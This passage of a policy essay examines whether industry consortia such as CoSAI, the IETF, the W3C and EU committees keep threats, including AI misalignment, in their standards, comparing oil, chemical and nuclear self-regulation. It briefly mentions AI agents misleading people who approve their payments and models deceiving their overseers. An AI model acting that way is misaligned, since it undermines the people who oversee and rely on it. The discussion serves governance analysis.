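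### The argument over untrustworthy endpoints

That success drew attention to RFC 3552's other assumption, that the endpoints themselves are not compromised. *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) gives "Success!" as its first reason why a threat model based on communications alone was becoming outdated. As the network became harder to spy on, attackers moved to the endpoints. Arkko worked at the telecoms company Ericsson, and Farrell had co-written RFC 7258.

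Web tracking is one of their examples. A tracking company persuades many sites to include a tiny invisible image from its server. Whenever Alice's browser loads the image, it sends the tracker an identifying cookie and the address of the page she is reading, so the tracker can work out which pages she visits across those sites. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the tracker is one end of the encrypted connection. Another example is the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address. Encrypting these lookups hides them from people on the network, but early versions sent many of them to a few large companies, which then became attractive targets for surveillance.

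Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, proposed a small change to the text that would have designers assume only that the system running the protocol is uncompromised, and try to limit the damage if the other parties "become compromised or do not act in the best interests" of that system. Alice's browser could still rely on her computer, but no longer on the shop's good behaviour. The draft suggests several ways to limit the damage, including short-lived keys and public logs that let outsiders catch a certificate authority misbehaving.

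The proposal met resistance before the drafts appeared. Rescorla said in the January exchange that a communications protocol still can't do much if you don't trust the endpoints. He saw the real novelty as the browser running many mutually untrusted programs on the same machine. Brian Carpenter, another participant, feared that a debate about abstract models would distract from the practical purpose of RFC 3552, which was to stop authors from writing that their memo did not discuss security.

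The IAB started a program on the question in February 2020. According to its charter, IETF's *Internet Threat Model (model-t)*, the program aimed to offer the IETF a possible update, since the IAB has no authority to change such a rule itself. The text had to be short and simple enough for anyone who writes a specification. The charter also ruled out searching for the "one true perspective" on priorities such as privacy, the centralisation of data and the needs of company networks.

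The program's initial term was six months, but it lasted two and a half years and ended without changing the sentence about end systems. *iabopen* (2022), a machine-generated summary of an IAB meeting that July, reports that the program was to be closed for lack of engagement and that some participants objected. Arkko (2022), in *Considering closing model-t and continuing the work in other ways*, suggested that the problem might need a wider set of people. When the IAB closed the program in September, it called the topic important and moved the discussion to a general mailing list.

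Nobody voted against including the untrustworthy endpoint in the threat model. It also doesn't count as dropped, because the proposal to include it never became part of an official version. Many IETF participants work for companies that run the servers in question, which may have mattered, but the announcements don't show that it did. A threat model that covers almost everyone is also hard to write briefly.

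The reformers also disagreed about which endpoint mattered. Lazanski (2023), in *A User-Focused Internet Threat Model*, wanted more attention to malware and ransomware, and complained that the internet's design had changed with little thought for cyber defence, making many tools for detecting attacks obsolete. Someone who defends a company network may want to inspect traffic that a privacy advocate wants to encrypt, so both could agree that RFC 3552 was incomplete and still reject each other's replacement.

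Some of the work continued in narrower forms. IAB minutes from November 2022 in the IETF archive list two drafts under consideration, one on sharing no more data than a task needs and one on dividing data so that no single company sees all of it. A separate document, about the numbers that protocols use to label packets and connections, did amend RFC 3552. According to the IETF record, that work was too small to justify a working group. Participants evidently found it easier to agree on a precise technical addition than on a new adversary.

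Rescorla himself doesn't carry the old assumption over to AI. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), he describes AI systems as full of "mutually suspicious actors", including model providers, customers, sources of training data and outside services. He warns that a malicious provider could misuse data or return dangerous answers. He doesn't list the model as an actor with its own aims, and he attributes its unprompted failures to unpredictability. But he reports that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave even when nobody attacks it, and to limit the damage. This is close to what Arkko and Farrell wanted for the far end of a connection, and it goes further than Google's SAIF, which attributed harm mostly to attackers and ordinary faults.

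### A film and its viewer

At the W3C, the dispute over the adversary was out in the open from the start. Streaming services used to rely on browser plug-ins such as Microsoft's Silverlight to stop people from copying films, and browser makers wanted to get rid of plug-ins. In February 2012, employees of Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which gives web pages a standard way to play protected video:

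1. The page finds an encrypted film and asks the browser for a decryption module, a closed piece of software such as Google's Widevine or Microsoft's PlayReady.
2. The module creates a licence request, which the page passes to the streaming service's licence server.
3. The server decides whether the viewer may watch, and returns a key in a form that only the module can use.
4. The module decrypts the film for display without giving the viewer the key or an unencrypted file.

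EME standardises the communication between the page and the browser. It doesn't specify the commercial modules, which remain secret.

| | TLS | EME with a commercial module |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Whatever two parties send each other | The film |
| Adversary | Someone on the network | Anyone who might copy the film, including the viewer |
| Trusted components | The computers at both ends | The decryption module and the licence server |

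With TLS, Alice and the shop both want to keep her card number from outsiders, whereas EME treats Alice, the customer, as a possible adversary and uses a program on her own computer to keep secrets from her. This adversary came from the film business, because studios' contracts with streaming services already required copy protection, which the plug-ins had provided for years.

The EME specification contains two threat models, because it protects the viewer from websites as well as the film from the viewer. To protect the viewer, the final text restricts EME to encrypted connections and requires that the identifiers a module gives to websites differ from site to site, which makes tracking harder.

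### The supporters' case

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and directed the W3C, gave the fullest public defence in February 2017. He argued that the W3C could not abolish copy protection, because studios would still demand it and browser companies could build it without the W3C's approval. He added that if the web couldn't show protected films, people would watch them in separate apps, which can often collect more information about a user than a web page can.

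Supporters also considered EME safer than the plug-ins it replaced. Plug-ins had wide access to the computer and a long record of security holes, while a browser can confine a decryption module to a sandbox, an isolated area with few permissions. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, disliked copy protection but feared losing users who wanted to watch films, so it adopted EME with such a sandbox in 2014. A common interface would also spare video sites from writing different code for every browser and let them use HTML's built-in captions and controls, which help people with disabilities.

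Most of this was realistic. All the major browsers supported EME before the W3C approved it, so a refusal would not have removed it from anyone's computer. But that existing support also weakens the claim that the W3C's approval was needed to make viewing safer. By 2017, the W3C's main remaining influence was over the conditions attached to its endorsement.

### The proposed protection for researchers

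The condition opponents wanted most concerned Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to circumvent technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if they copy nothing. Someone who takes apart a decryption module to look for security flaws may therefore risk a lawsuit. Because of this risk, a Princeton researcher who had found flaws in the copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs in 2005 delayed warning the public for several weeks while he consulted lawyers. US officials later allowed some good-faith security research, but that exemption needs renewal every three years, and other countries have their own laws.

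The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the W3C in 2013 and opposed EME there. It then proposed a compromise in which EME could go ahead if members signed a covenant not to use anti-circumvention laws against anyone who had not also broken another law, such as copyright law. This would have protected security researchers, people who adapt video for disabled viewers, and companies that build compatible products. The EFF modelled the covenant on the W3C's patent policy, under which members promise not to charge for patents that a standard requires.

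The covenant would have added to EME's threat model the possibility that the trusted module might harm the viewer. Pirates could have posed as researchers, but companies could still have sued them for copyright infringement. Berners-Lee objected more persuasively that fixing the law, which he agreed was flawed, was a job for legislators. A standards body that made the covenant compulsory might also have lost the companies it needed.

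The W3C renewed the working group in 2016 without the covenant, and its staff drafted voluntary guidelines on how companies should treat people who report flaws. In July 2017, Berners-Lee overruled the remaining objections and approved EME. The W3C made a nonbinding recommendation that companies not use anti-circumvention laws to block security and privacy research.

The EFF appealed, which no member had done before, and gathered enough support to force a vote of the membership. Of the 185 votes, 108 (58.4%) were in favour of publishing EME, 57 (30.8%) were against and 20 (10.8%) were abstentions. Fewer than half of the members took part. The W3C published EME as a standard on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day, complaining that the W3C had gone ahead without consensus and that EME's backers had refused to compromise.

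The EFF had a point about consensus, which the W3C's rules defined as substantial support with no formal objection. EME had several formal objections. The rules also allowed the director to proceed over objections, so the decision was legitimate, but EME is an example of a majority prevailing over a determined minority, not of consensus weakening a text. The vote doesn't show how many members opposed the covenant, because they voted on EME as a whole.

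### The power to build without the standards body

Early public opposition did not change the adversary at the W3C. Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML specification and worked for Google, called EME unethical in the month Google proposed it, and the opposition lasted more than five years. EME's backers prevailed largely because they controlled the browsers and the films. At the IETF, Netscape's assumption had become normal before anyone examined it closely, and by 2020 its critics had to replace a rule that thousands of engineers had learned.

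RFC 7258 is the exception, since the IETF finished it eleven months after the first Snowden articles. Mass surveillance had caused a public scandal, and the attacker was an outsider whom engineers at competing companies could all oppose. The untrustworthy endpoint had caused less scandal and was harder for them to oppose together, since it might be a participant's own employer.

These two histories can't show how often standards bodies keep the adversary their sponsors propose. Both are well documented because people fought about them, and a committee that quietly adds a missing adversary leaves a thinner record. It is also impossible to know whether the covenant would have made viewers safer, or whether Arkko and Farrell's wording would have changed a single protocol. Neither dispute concerned mass deaths or a system that nobody could stop, so they are weak evidence on whether agreement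 weakens the entries on catastrophic risk.

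## Why would agreement among many members change the list of threats?

When a company hands a list of threats to a consortium, members with different products, customers and lawyers edit it. Some of the pressures on them shorten the list and others lengthen it, so we can't predict from the number of members alone whether an entry on misalignment would survive.

The best-known pressure is the veto. If every member must agree, the one with the strongest objection decides whether a threat is listed. For example, most members might want an entry on AI agents that mislead the person who approves the agents' payments, but a company that sells approval software could delay it for months.

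Members may also object to listing a threat because they fear liability. A customer can copy a published list into a contract, and after an accident a lawyer can ask why a company ignored a threat that it had helped to describe. What a member says in a committee can bind it later. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) recounts how Dell and other computer makers certified in the early 1990s that they knew of no patents covering a new design for faster graphics. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Dell began to assert such a patent after the industry had sold 1.4 million computers with the design. Dell settled in 1995 and agreed not to enforce the patent. That case was about patents, however, and fear of liability may also lead members to list a threat, because a victim could sue a company for concealing a danger.

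Cost mostly discourages members from adding threats to the list, because each new threat may require another control. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) list significant annual compliance costs among the problems with Europe's AI standards, and say companies need at least twelve months to prepare. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he knows these costs well and has a stake in the subject.

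First drafts matter because most people comment on the text in front of them. For example, all fifteen risks in the list Google donated to CoSAI kept their names. A committee can also inherit a draft from another. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the European committee for AI standards can adopt texts directly from ISO and its sister body, the IEC, whose AI committee has been working since 2018.

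New members tend to lengthen a list because each adds threats from its own bad experiences. CoSAI's members, for example, more than doubled Google's list in nine months. A company can avoid some of the pressure to change its list by choosing which industry body to approach, or by founding one.

### A threat that any member can block

A simple model shows how vetoes and new members work against each other. Suppose each of a consortium's n members independently proposes a given threat with probability a, blocks it with probability b, and otherwise stays neutral. The threat enters the list if at least one member proposes it and nobody blocks it.

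The chance that nobody blocks it is (1 − b)ⁿ. That includes the cases in which every member is neutral and the threat never comes up, which have probability (1 − a − b)ⁿ. Subtracting them gives:

probability that the threat enters = (1 − b)ⁿ − (1 − a − b)ⁿ

Suppose a is 0.10 and b is 0.05, so that each member is twice as likely to propose the threat as to block it. A company working alone includes it with probability 0.10. The probability peaks at about 0.40 with ten members, when somebody is fairly likely to propose the threat and it is still more likely than not that nobody objects. It falls back to about 0.10 with forty-five members, roughly the number of partner organisations that CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) reported, because in a group that large somebody will almost certainly block the threat.

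Other rules give very different results with the same numbers:

| Rule | 1 member | 10 members | 45 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new threat enters unless someone blocks it | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A new threat enters if more members propose it than oppose it | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| A threat already in the draft stays unless someone objects and nobody defends it | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

In the second row, neutral members abstain. If the rules counted abstentions as votes against, a threat that only a tenth of the members wanted would almost never get onto the list. So the effect of "majority voting" depends heavily on how the rules count abstentions.

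The third row is the most relevant to donated frameworks. When forty-five members need consensus to change a draft, a threat already in it is about ten times as likely to end up in the final text as one that somebody has to add, because any member can veto a change. If Google had included misalignment in its donation, a rule of this kind would have made it hard to remove.

I have to be strict about what these numbers mean: they are invented, and nobody has measured a or b for any real threat.

 

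A small change in each member's probability of blocking a threat can greatly change the chance that the consortium lists it. If that probability is 0.01 instead of 0.05, a consortium of forty-five members lists the threat with probability 0.63 instead of 0.10.

Real members are not independent either, because they share customers, insurers and law firms, and they talk to each other before meetings. If forty-five companies always acted as one, the result would be the same as for a single company, and if they formed ten blocs, it would be 0.40. The model also leaves out bargaining. A member who dislikes an entry can often get its wording narrowed, which is easier than blocking it and attracts less attention.

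### Simcoe's study of delay at the IETF

The best data on conflict in a standards body come from the IETF, which archives nearly everything. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) linked a slowdown in the IETF's work between 1993 and 2003 to the commercialisation of the internet. The figures here come from the article's 2010 draft.

Simcoe starts with a model in which each member of a committee sponsors a rival technology and the committee can choose only one. The technologies improve over time, so some delay is useful. In each round, the member with the best technology makes an offer, which may include concessions such as cheap patent licences, and the offer passes only if everyone else accepts it. If winning is worth a lot and concessions are a poor substitute for it, the other members hold out for too long.

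To test this, Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, collected 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups. He measured commercial interest by the share of addresses on a group's mailing list that belonged to companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Because companies may join the groups with the hardest technical problems, he compared two kinds of document within the IETF. Standards carry the IETF's endorsement, which makes them worth fighting over, while informational and experimental documents go through the same publication process without it. If hard problems caused the delay, both kinds should take longer to publish as companies join, but if companies were fighting over the endorsement, only standards should.

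Each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Companies' share grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. The estimate ranges from 5.4 to 12.3 days across the versions that use this comparison.

Simcoe measured how long committees took to agree, not what they left out, which limits what we can conclude about threat models from his study. A list of threats also differs from a choice between rival technologies because it can include every member's entry. The easiest way to settle an argument may be to include both threats, which would produce longer lists. Members still come into conflict when an entry gives one of them an expensive duty. CoSAI's members could add an entry on forgotten servers without much argument, but an entry requiring model developers to investigate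 what goals their models had learned would put most of the work on a few members.

Delay can still affect content when a document has a release date. A threat that takes eight months longer to agree on may miss the version that customers adopt. Simcoe also found that standards by academic and nonprofit authors took about five months longer than the other documents, possibly because these authors had less to trade. That result was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents within the same working group. If it holds for AI, misalignment researchers at universities and nonprofits would be at a disadvantage when they try to add a threat.

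### Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping

A company that expects trouble in one committee can go to another. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. In their model, the sponsor of an idea picks a body to certify it, the body studies it and decides whether to endorse it, and users then decide whether to adopt it. Some bodies care mainly about users, while others sympathise with the sponsor. A tougher body is more likely to refuse, but its endorsement persuades more users.

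This simplified example uses invented numbers. Users can see only part of a framework's value. The rest, its hidden quality, is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Users adopt the framework if its visible value plus its expected hidden quality is at least zero. A friendly body endorses any framework with a hidden quality of −1 or better, so users who see its endorsement expect a hidden quality of 0.5 on average. A tough body endorses only frameworks with a hidden quality of 1 or 2, which raises that average to 1.5.

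- If the visible value is 0, the friendly body's endorsement is enough. The sponsor gets it with probability 4/5, so it has no reason to risk the tough body.
- If the visible value is −1, users ignore the friendly body, since −1 + 0.5 is below zero. The sponsor can go to the tough body and succeed with probability 2/5. Or it can make a concession worth 0.5 to users, which is just enough to make the friendly body's endorsement work.

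Sponsors with attractive ideas therefore choose friendlier bodies and concede less. Chiao and colleagues tested this with a database of nearly 60 standards bodies and found that those more oriented towards sponsors demanded weaker concessions. The pattern was clearer in fields with many competing bodies, where sponsors have more choice. The concessions they measured were rules about licensing patents. Applying the result to threat models assumes that accepting an unwelcome threat is a similar kind of concession, which is plausible but untested.

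Google's choice of CoSAI partly fits the model. Google was a founding sponsor, and CoSAI's charter had named Google's framework as a possible contribution from the start. But a company that sincerely wanted others to improve its framework might have made the same choice.

In a more recent example, NVIDIA was a premier sponsor of CoSAI in February 2026 and launched a second group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says the group will use open technologies to fix and disclose vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Big tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the group also calls for regulatory support for open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". That position would make it awkward for a member to propose a threat entry on criminals who download a model and strip out its safeguards. However, NVIDIA didn't leave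 CoSAI to launch the alliance, and may just have wanted a group for a different subject.

### Who decides at CoSAI

The fourteen founding sponsors of the Coalition for Secure AI that OASIS Open named in July 2024 were all companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. By February 2026, the coalition had more than 40 partner organisations, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). Three of the ten premier sponsors named there, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler, are security companies, whose customers mainly pay them to keep attackers out.

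Each sponsor can appoint one voting member to the governing board, whatever it pays. CoSAI's *Join Us* lists annual dues of $70,000 for a premier sponsor, $2,600 to $31,500 for other companies, and $1,300 for academic institutions and some other nonprofit or public bodies. A university can have the same vote on the board as Google for less than 2% of the price. Seats on the technical committee are less equal, because the governance rules that CoSAI (2024) adopted and later updated entitle each premier and founding sponsor to one, while the board chooses a few members from outside the sponsors. Anyone may contribute text without paying.

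The rules for a decision depend on how formal it is:

| Decision | Who decides | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change a draft | Contributors to the workstream | "Lazy consensus", in which silence counts as agreement; at least seven working days for comments on major changes |
| Release a finished document | Technical committee, then governing board | Majority vote, then a call for consensus lasting three to five days; members may request a vote |
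| Approve a formal specification | Governing board | Special majority |
| Change the binding scope | Governing board | Special majority, and only to clarify or narrow it |

OASIS Open defines a special majority as at least two thirds of all voting members in favour and no more than a quarter against. On a board of forty-five, that means at least thirty votes in favour and at most eleven against, so no single member has a veto. One objection can matter more during drafting, when silence counts as agreement unless someone objects. The single-veto model therefore describes CoSAI's final decisions poorly and its early ones somewhat better.

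The last row of the table is unusual because OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) let a board narrow its project's scope after launch but never widen it. For example, CoSAI's members couldn't bring bias into scope even by a unanimous vote. A special majority could exclude misalignment, which the charter doesn't mention, by "removing ambiguity". The scope formally limits only documents on the way to becoming standards, which may be why CoSAI could publish a list with some entries that fit its charter badly.

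CoSAI has begun to admit organisations with other concerns. In March 2025 its board voted unanimously to invite OWASP, which *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (van der Veer, 2025) described as the first non-sponsor to get a seat on the technical committee. CoSAI (2026) later welcomed the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance have done their own work on misaligned agents and catastrophic risks, so both could propose entries that CoSAI's table lacked. The sponsors still decide which outsiders get these seats.

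An unfinished CoSAI plan could also add catastrophic risk to the list of threats. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* lists "responsible scaling policies", Anthropic's name for its frontier safety framework, among the proposed products of the workstream on risk governance. Judging by their titles, none of the six papers that CoSAI listed for its second year is about such a policy.

### Who sits on the European committee

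Participation is harder to measure at JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Its standards mainly concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so they are more relevant to discrimination than to loss of control.

The most widely cited count of members comes from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, whose *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that companies are writing the rules for their own products. Of the 143 members the group identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55% together (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Another 23 came from academia and 13 from civil society, according to *Big Tech's Influence on EU AI Standards Raises Concerns*.

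The headline figure includes consultancies, and without them companies' share is 38%. Some consultants work for technology companies, but others may advise public bodies or small firms. The committee publishes no list of participants, so the 143 people are a sample, and members who advertise their committee work are easier to find.

National standards bodies, not individual participants, cast the formal votes, and *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025) explains that CEN and CENELEC weight those votes by each country's population. A company therefore has to persuade a national body, though it may have employees in several countries who can try. Most of its influence probably comes earlier, when a small group of experts drafts the text.

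Other studies rely on interviews and earlier research instead of a count. Most of the experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* attributes most participation to multinationals that can afford teams of specialists. Kilian and colleagues also complain of an imbalance, but they are mainly concerned about startups. All three sources describe an advantage for large companies, but they differ on who loses most from it.

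The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) states that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and that participants must follow a code of conduct, which they are told about at the start of every meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory was not satisfied, and its complaint led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

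### Does membership predict content?

None of these counts compares a committee's membership with the threats included in its text. University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises an argument by Yeung and Shaw that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests and weaken protection for other people. They propose that the European Commission take charge of politically contested standards. Their account of how companies could influence standards is credible, but they don't measure how often this happens.

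Leiponen (2008), which Simcoe cites, found that a company's position in a network of alliances was correlated with the success of its proposals for wireless standards. Well-connected companies may have succeeded because of their allies, or they may have had more allies because their technology was better.

Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco all sponsored CoSAI and had people on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list for agents, yet only OWASP's list covers misaligned agents. CoSAI's list omits misalignment even though two of its founding sponsors, Anthropic and OpenAI, have their own policies on it. Each document's subject, its first draft and the individuals who took part seem to have mattered more than which companies were members, though two documents are too few to be sure.

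A better test is possible at CoSAI. OASIS Open's rules forbid anyone to delete contributions from a project's repository, and the discussions are public. A researcher could list every proposed risk, note the proposer's employer, and record whether the risk was accepted, narrowed or refused. This would give rough estimates of a and b. Outsiders can't do the same for JTC 21 without its records.

### The case for company experts

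Companies have a strong reply to complaints about how many of them are members, because they employ most of the people who know how these systems fail. They see attacks on their own products, run tests that outsiders can't, and know which controls are practical. CoSAI added several risks that few people outside the industry would have thought of, such as credentials that work in another customer's system. Even Gardhouse and colleagues, who worry about industry influence, say that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise needed to oversee agents.

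A broader committee doesn't necessarily have more expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that members of the ISO and IEC committee on AI mostly lack deep technical expertise in AI, compared with the staff of government AI safety institutes. Companies therefore aren't the only source of experts, but the institutes had mostly stayed out of the committee's work and would have to join through their national standards bodies. In Davenport's slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, the convenor of one of JTC 21's working groups asks for more experts and marks the section on measuring bias "help welcomed".

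Expertise also doesn't remove a conflict of interest. A developer is best placed to know whether its model deceives the people overseeing it, but it may have the most to lose if a standard requires it to find out. One solution is to let companies supply the evidence and have someone else settle disputes. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, by Farrell and Simcoe, shows in a theoretical model that a neutral party who can break deadlocks may do better than letting members hold out until one side gives in, even if that party knows less than the members do. The chairs of the EU's Code of Practice had a similar role, and they also knew the subject well.

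## Have other industries' shared standards kept catastrophic risks in view?

Company experts also wrote safety standards in industries where one failure can kill thousands of people or bring down a bank. The nuclear power industry has a better record of paying attention to rare disasters than offshore oil, chemicals or banking. Standards for American offshore drilling and for bank trading both had serious gaps in how they covered the worst losses. The best study of the chemical industry measured routine pollution, so it provides little evidence about disasters.

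### Offshore oil and the "lowest common denominator"

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed eleven men. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, whose 2011 report discusses the industry's standards in the chapter *Changing Business as Usual*.

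The American Petroleum Institute (API) led the writing of these standards, which the Interior Department had long adopted as regulations. API was also the industry's main lobbyist, and the commission concluded that this role had damaged its work on safety. One industry representative told the commission that API's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach, instead of the industry's best practice. Because regulators relied on API, the weaknesses in its standards carried over into federal regulations.

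Some of the gaps were closely related to the causes of the accident. Cement seals a well against oil and gas, but no meaningful federal rule covered how to cement a well or test the cement. No rule covered the negative-pressure test either, in which the crew lowers the pressure in a well to see whether anything leaks in. API had also opposed for years a requirement that every company show it had a complete safety management system. Britain had introduced such a requirement almost two decades earlier, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

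The "lowest common denominator" charge is based on what industry officials told the commission, not on a comparison of drafts. Those statements are good evidence that the standards were weak, but they don't establish that API's members removed a requirement from an earlier draft.

API replied on the day the report came out. In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), API's Erik Milito accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" because of a single incident. API pointed to its more than 235 standards for exploration and production, 80 of them cited in government regulations. The number of standards does not show how demanding they were, and API's reply did not address the effect of its lobbying or the complaint that its standards were too easy to meet. Macondo was also not entirely isolated, since companies had reported 79 losses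 of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009.

After the disaster, API filled some of the gaps. It strengthened its standard for blowout preventers, the valves that close off a runaway well, and a few months later announced new standards for deepwater wells and high-pressure equipment (API, 2013). An official report in December 2011 had questioned whether the industry's efforts would last, because its research had focused disproportionately on finding and producing oil (Los Angeles Times, *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill*, 2011). Milito defended the industry's research.

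A recent disaster can also focus attention too narrowly. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, companies and regulators made tankers safer but did little to apply the lessons to deepwater drilling. After the Macondo blowout, the industry designed its new containment equipment for a repeat of that accident. The commission noted that this equipment couldn't have contained a spill like the one at the Ixtoc well in 1979, where the rig collapsed on top of the well.

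A company can steadily reduce the accidents it counts while a much larger one becomes more likely. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but in the same decade an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls and sprains, instead of the control of major hazards.

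### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted in 1989 as a condition of membership. It contained more than 100 management practices, including some for preventing major accidents.

The codes prescribed activities but not results. Companies had to reduce waste, for example, but each decided by how much. They assessed their own progress, and nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

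In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used federal data on toxic releases from 3,606 facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. To compare them fairly, they made two adjustments:

- They weighted each chemical by its danger. A pound of a substance so toxic that companies must report a one-pound spill counted as 1. A pound of isopropyl alcohol, with a reporting limit of 5,000 pounds, counted as 1/5,000.
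- They compared each facility's releases with the amount they would expect from its size and its branch of the industry that year.

Firms in the programme were dirtier than comparable firms at the start. From 1990, members improved no faster than non-members, and in one type of statistical model they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the study is better evidence that the programme had no measurable benefit than that it did harm. The whole industry's weighted releases fell by nearly half. King and Lenox acknowledge that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies that had not joined.

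Their explanation is that membership made careful and careless companies look alike. A company with a poor record could join to improve its reputation and then do little. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes this as a general risk when one member's failure harms the whole industry, since each company can leave the expensive work to others.

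King and Lenox's study can't show whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely, because it measured toxic releases. A factory could halve its routine releases and still have a faulty valve on a tank of lethal gas. King and Lenox used releases partly because major accidents are too rare to judge a particular firm by.

The industry later tightened the programme. It said it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King lists impartial checks and outside pressure among the features of effective programmes. He also cites a government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

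### How nuclear companies inspect each other

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Power companies founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, checks whether plants obey the law, while INPO compares them with stricter standards that it develops with the industry.

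*Changing Business as Usual* describes how an inspection worked in 2010:

1. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the plant. Some were INPO staff and others worked at other companies' plants.
2. The team spent two weeks at the site, where it watched people work and tested control-room crews in a simulator.
3. INPO wrote a confidential report and graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
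4. Once a year, INPO's president told the chief executives of all the companies every plant's grade in a closed meeting. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

A grade of 5, which INPO last gave in the late 1980s, triggered a shutdown. The system has changed somewhat since then. In NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, INPO says it visits plants about every two years, alternating between full reviews by 18 to 25 experts and visits whose size depends on the plant's performance. It still scores them from 1 to 5. If a company doesn't respond to criticism, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend the company's membership.

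INPO's influence first became clear at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. Starting in 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company responded inadequately, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the company submitted a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

People disagree about why this system works. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of American Electric Power called the involvement of chief executives "the key to the success of INPO". King and Lenox put more weight on the NRC, citing the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Peach Bottom fits both accounts, because INPO had been complaining for years before the regulator closed the plant, but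 criticism from other companies finally forced the managers out of their jobs.

INPO also avoids API's conflict of interest. It doesn't campaign for nuclear power in the media or in legislatures, because that could damage its credibility. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the oil industry to create a similar safety body, separate from API. The industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but made it part of API.

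### Why one plant's accident threatens the others

Nuclear companies have an unusually direct interest in each other's safety because they share the bill for a major accident. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site carries $500 million of insurance for claims by the public. If the damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the shares are equal.

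Suppose an accident causes $5.25 billion of damage. The plant's insurance pays $0.5 billion, and the remaining $4.75 billion is split evenly among the 95 reactors, at $50 million each. A company that owns ten reactors elsewhere, all with perfect records, would owe $500 million.

Insurance also makes it hard to leave INPO. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover for cleaning up a damaged site, and only one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, provides it. The insurer, which the industry owns, charges less for plants with good INPO grades and expects its customers to belong to INPO or demonstrate equivalent oversight. A company that left INPO could therefore lose the insurance it needs to operate. As of the commission's 2011 report, no company had left.

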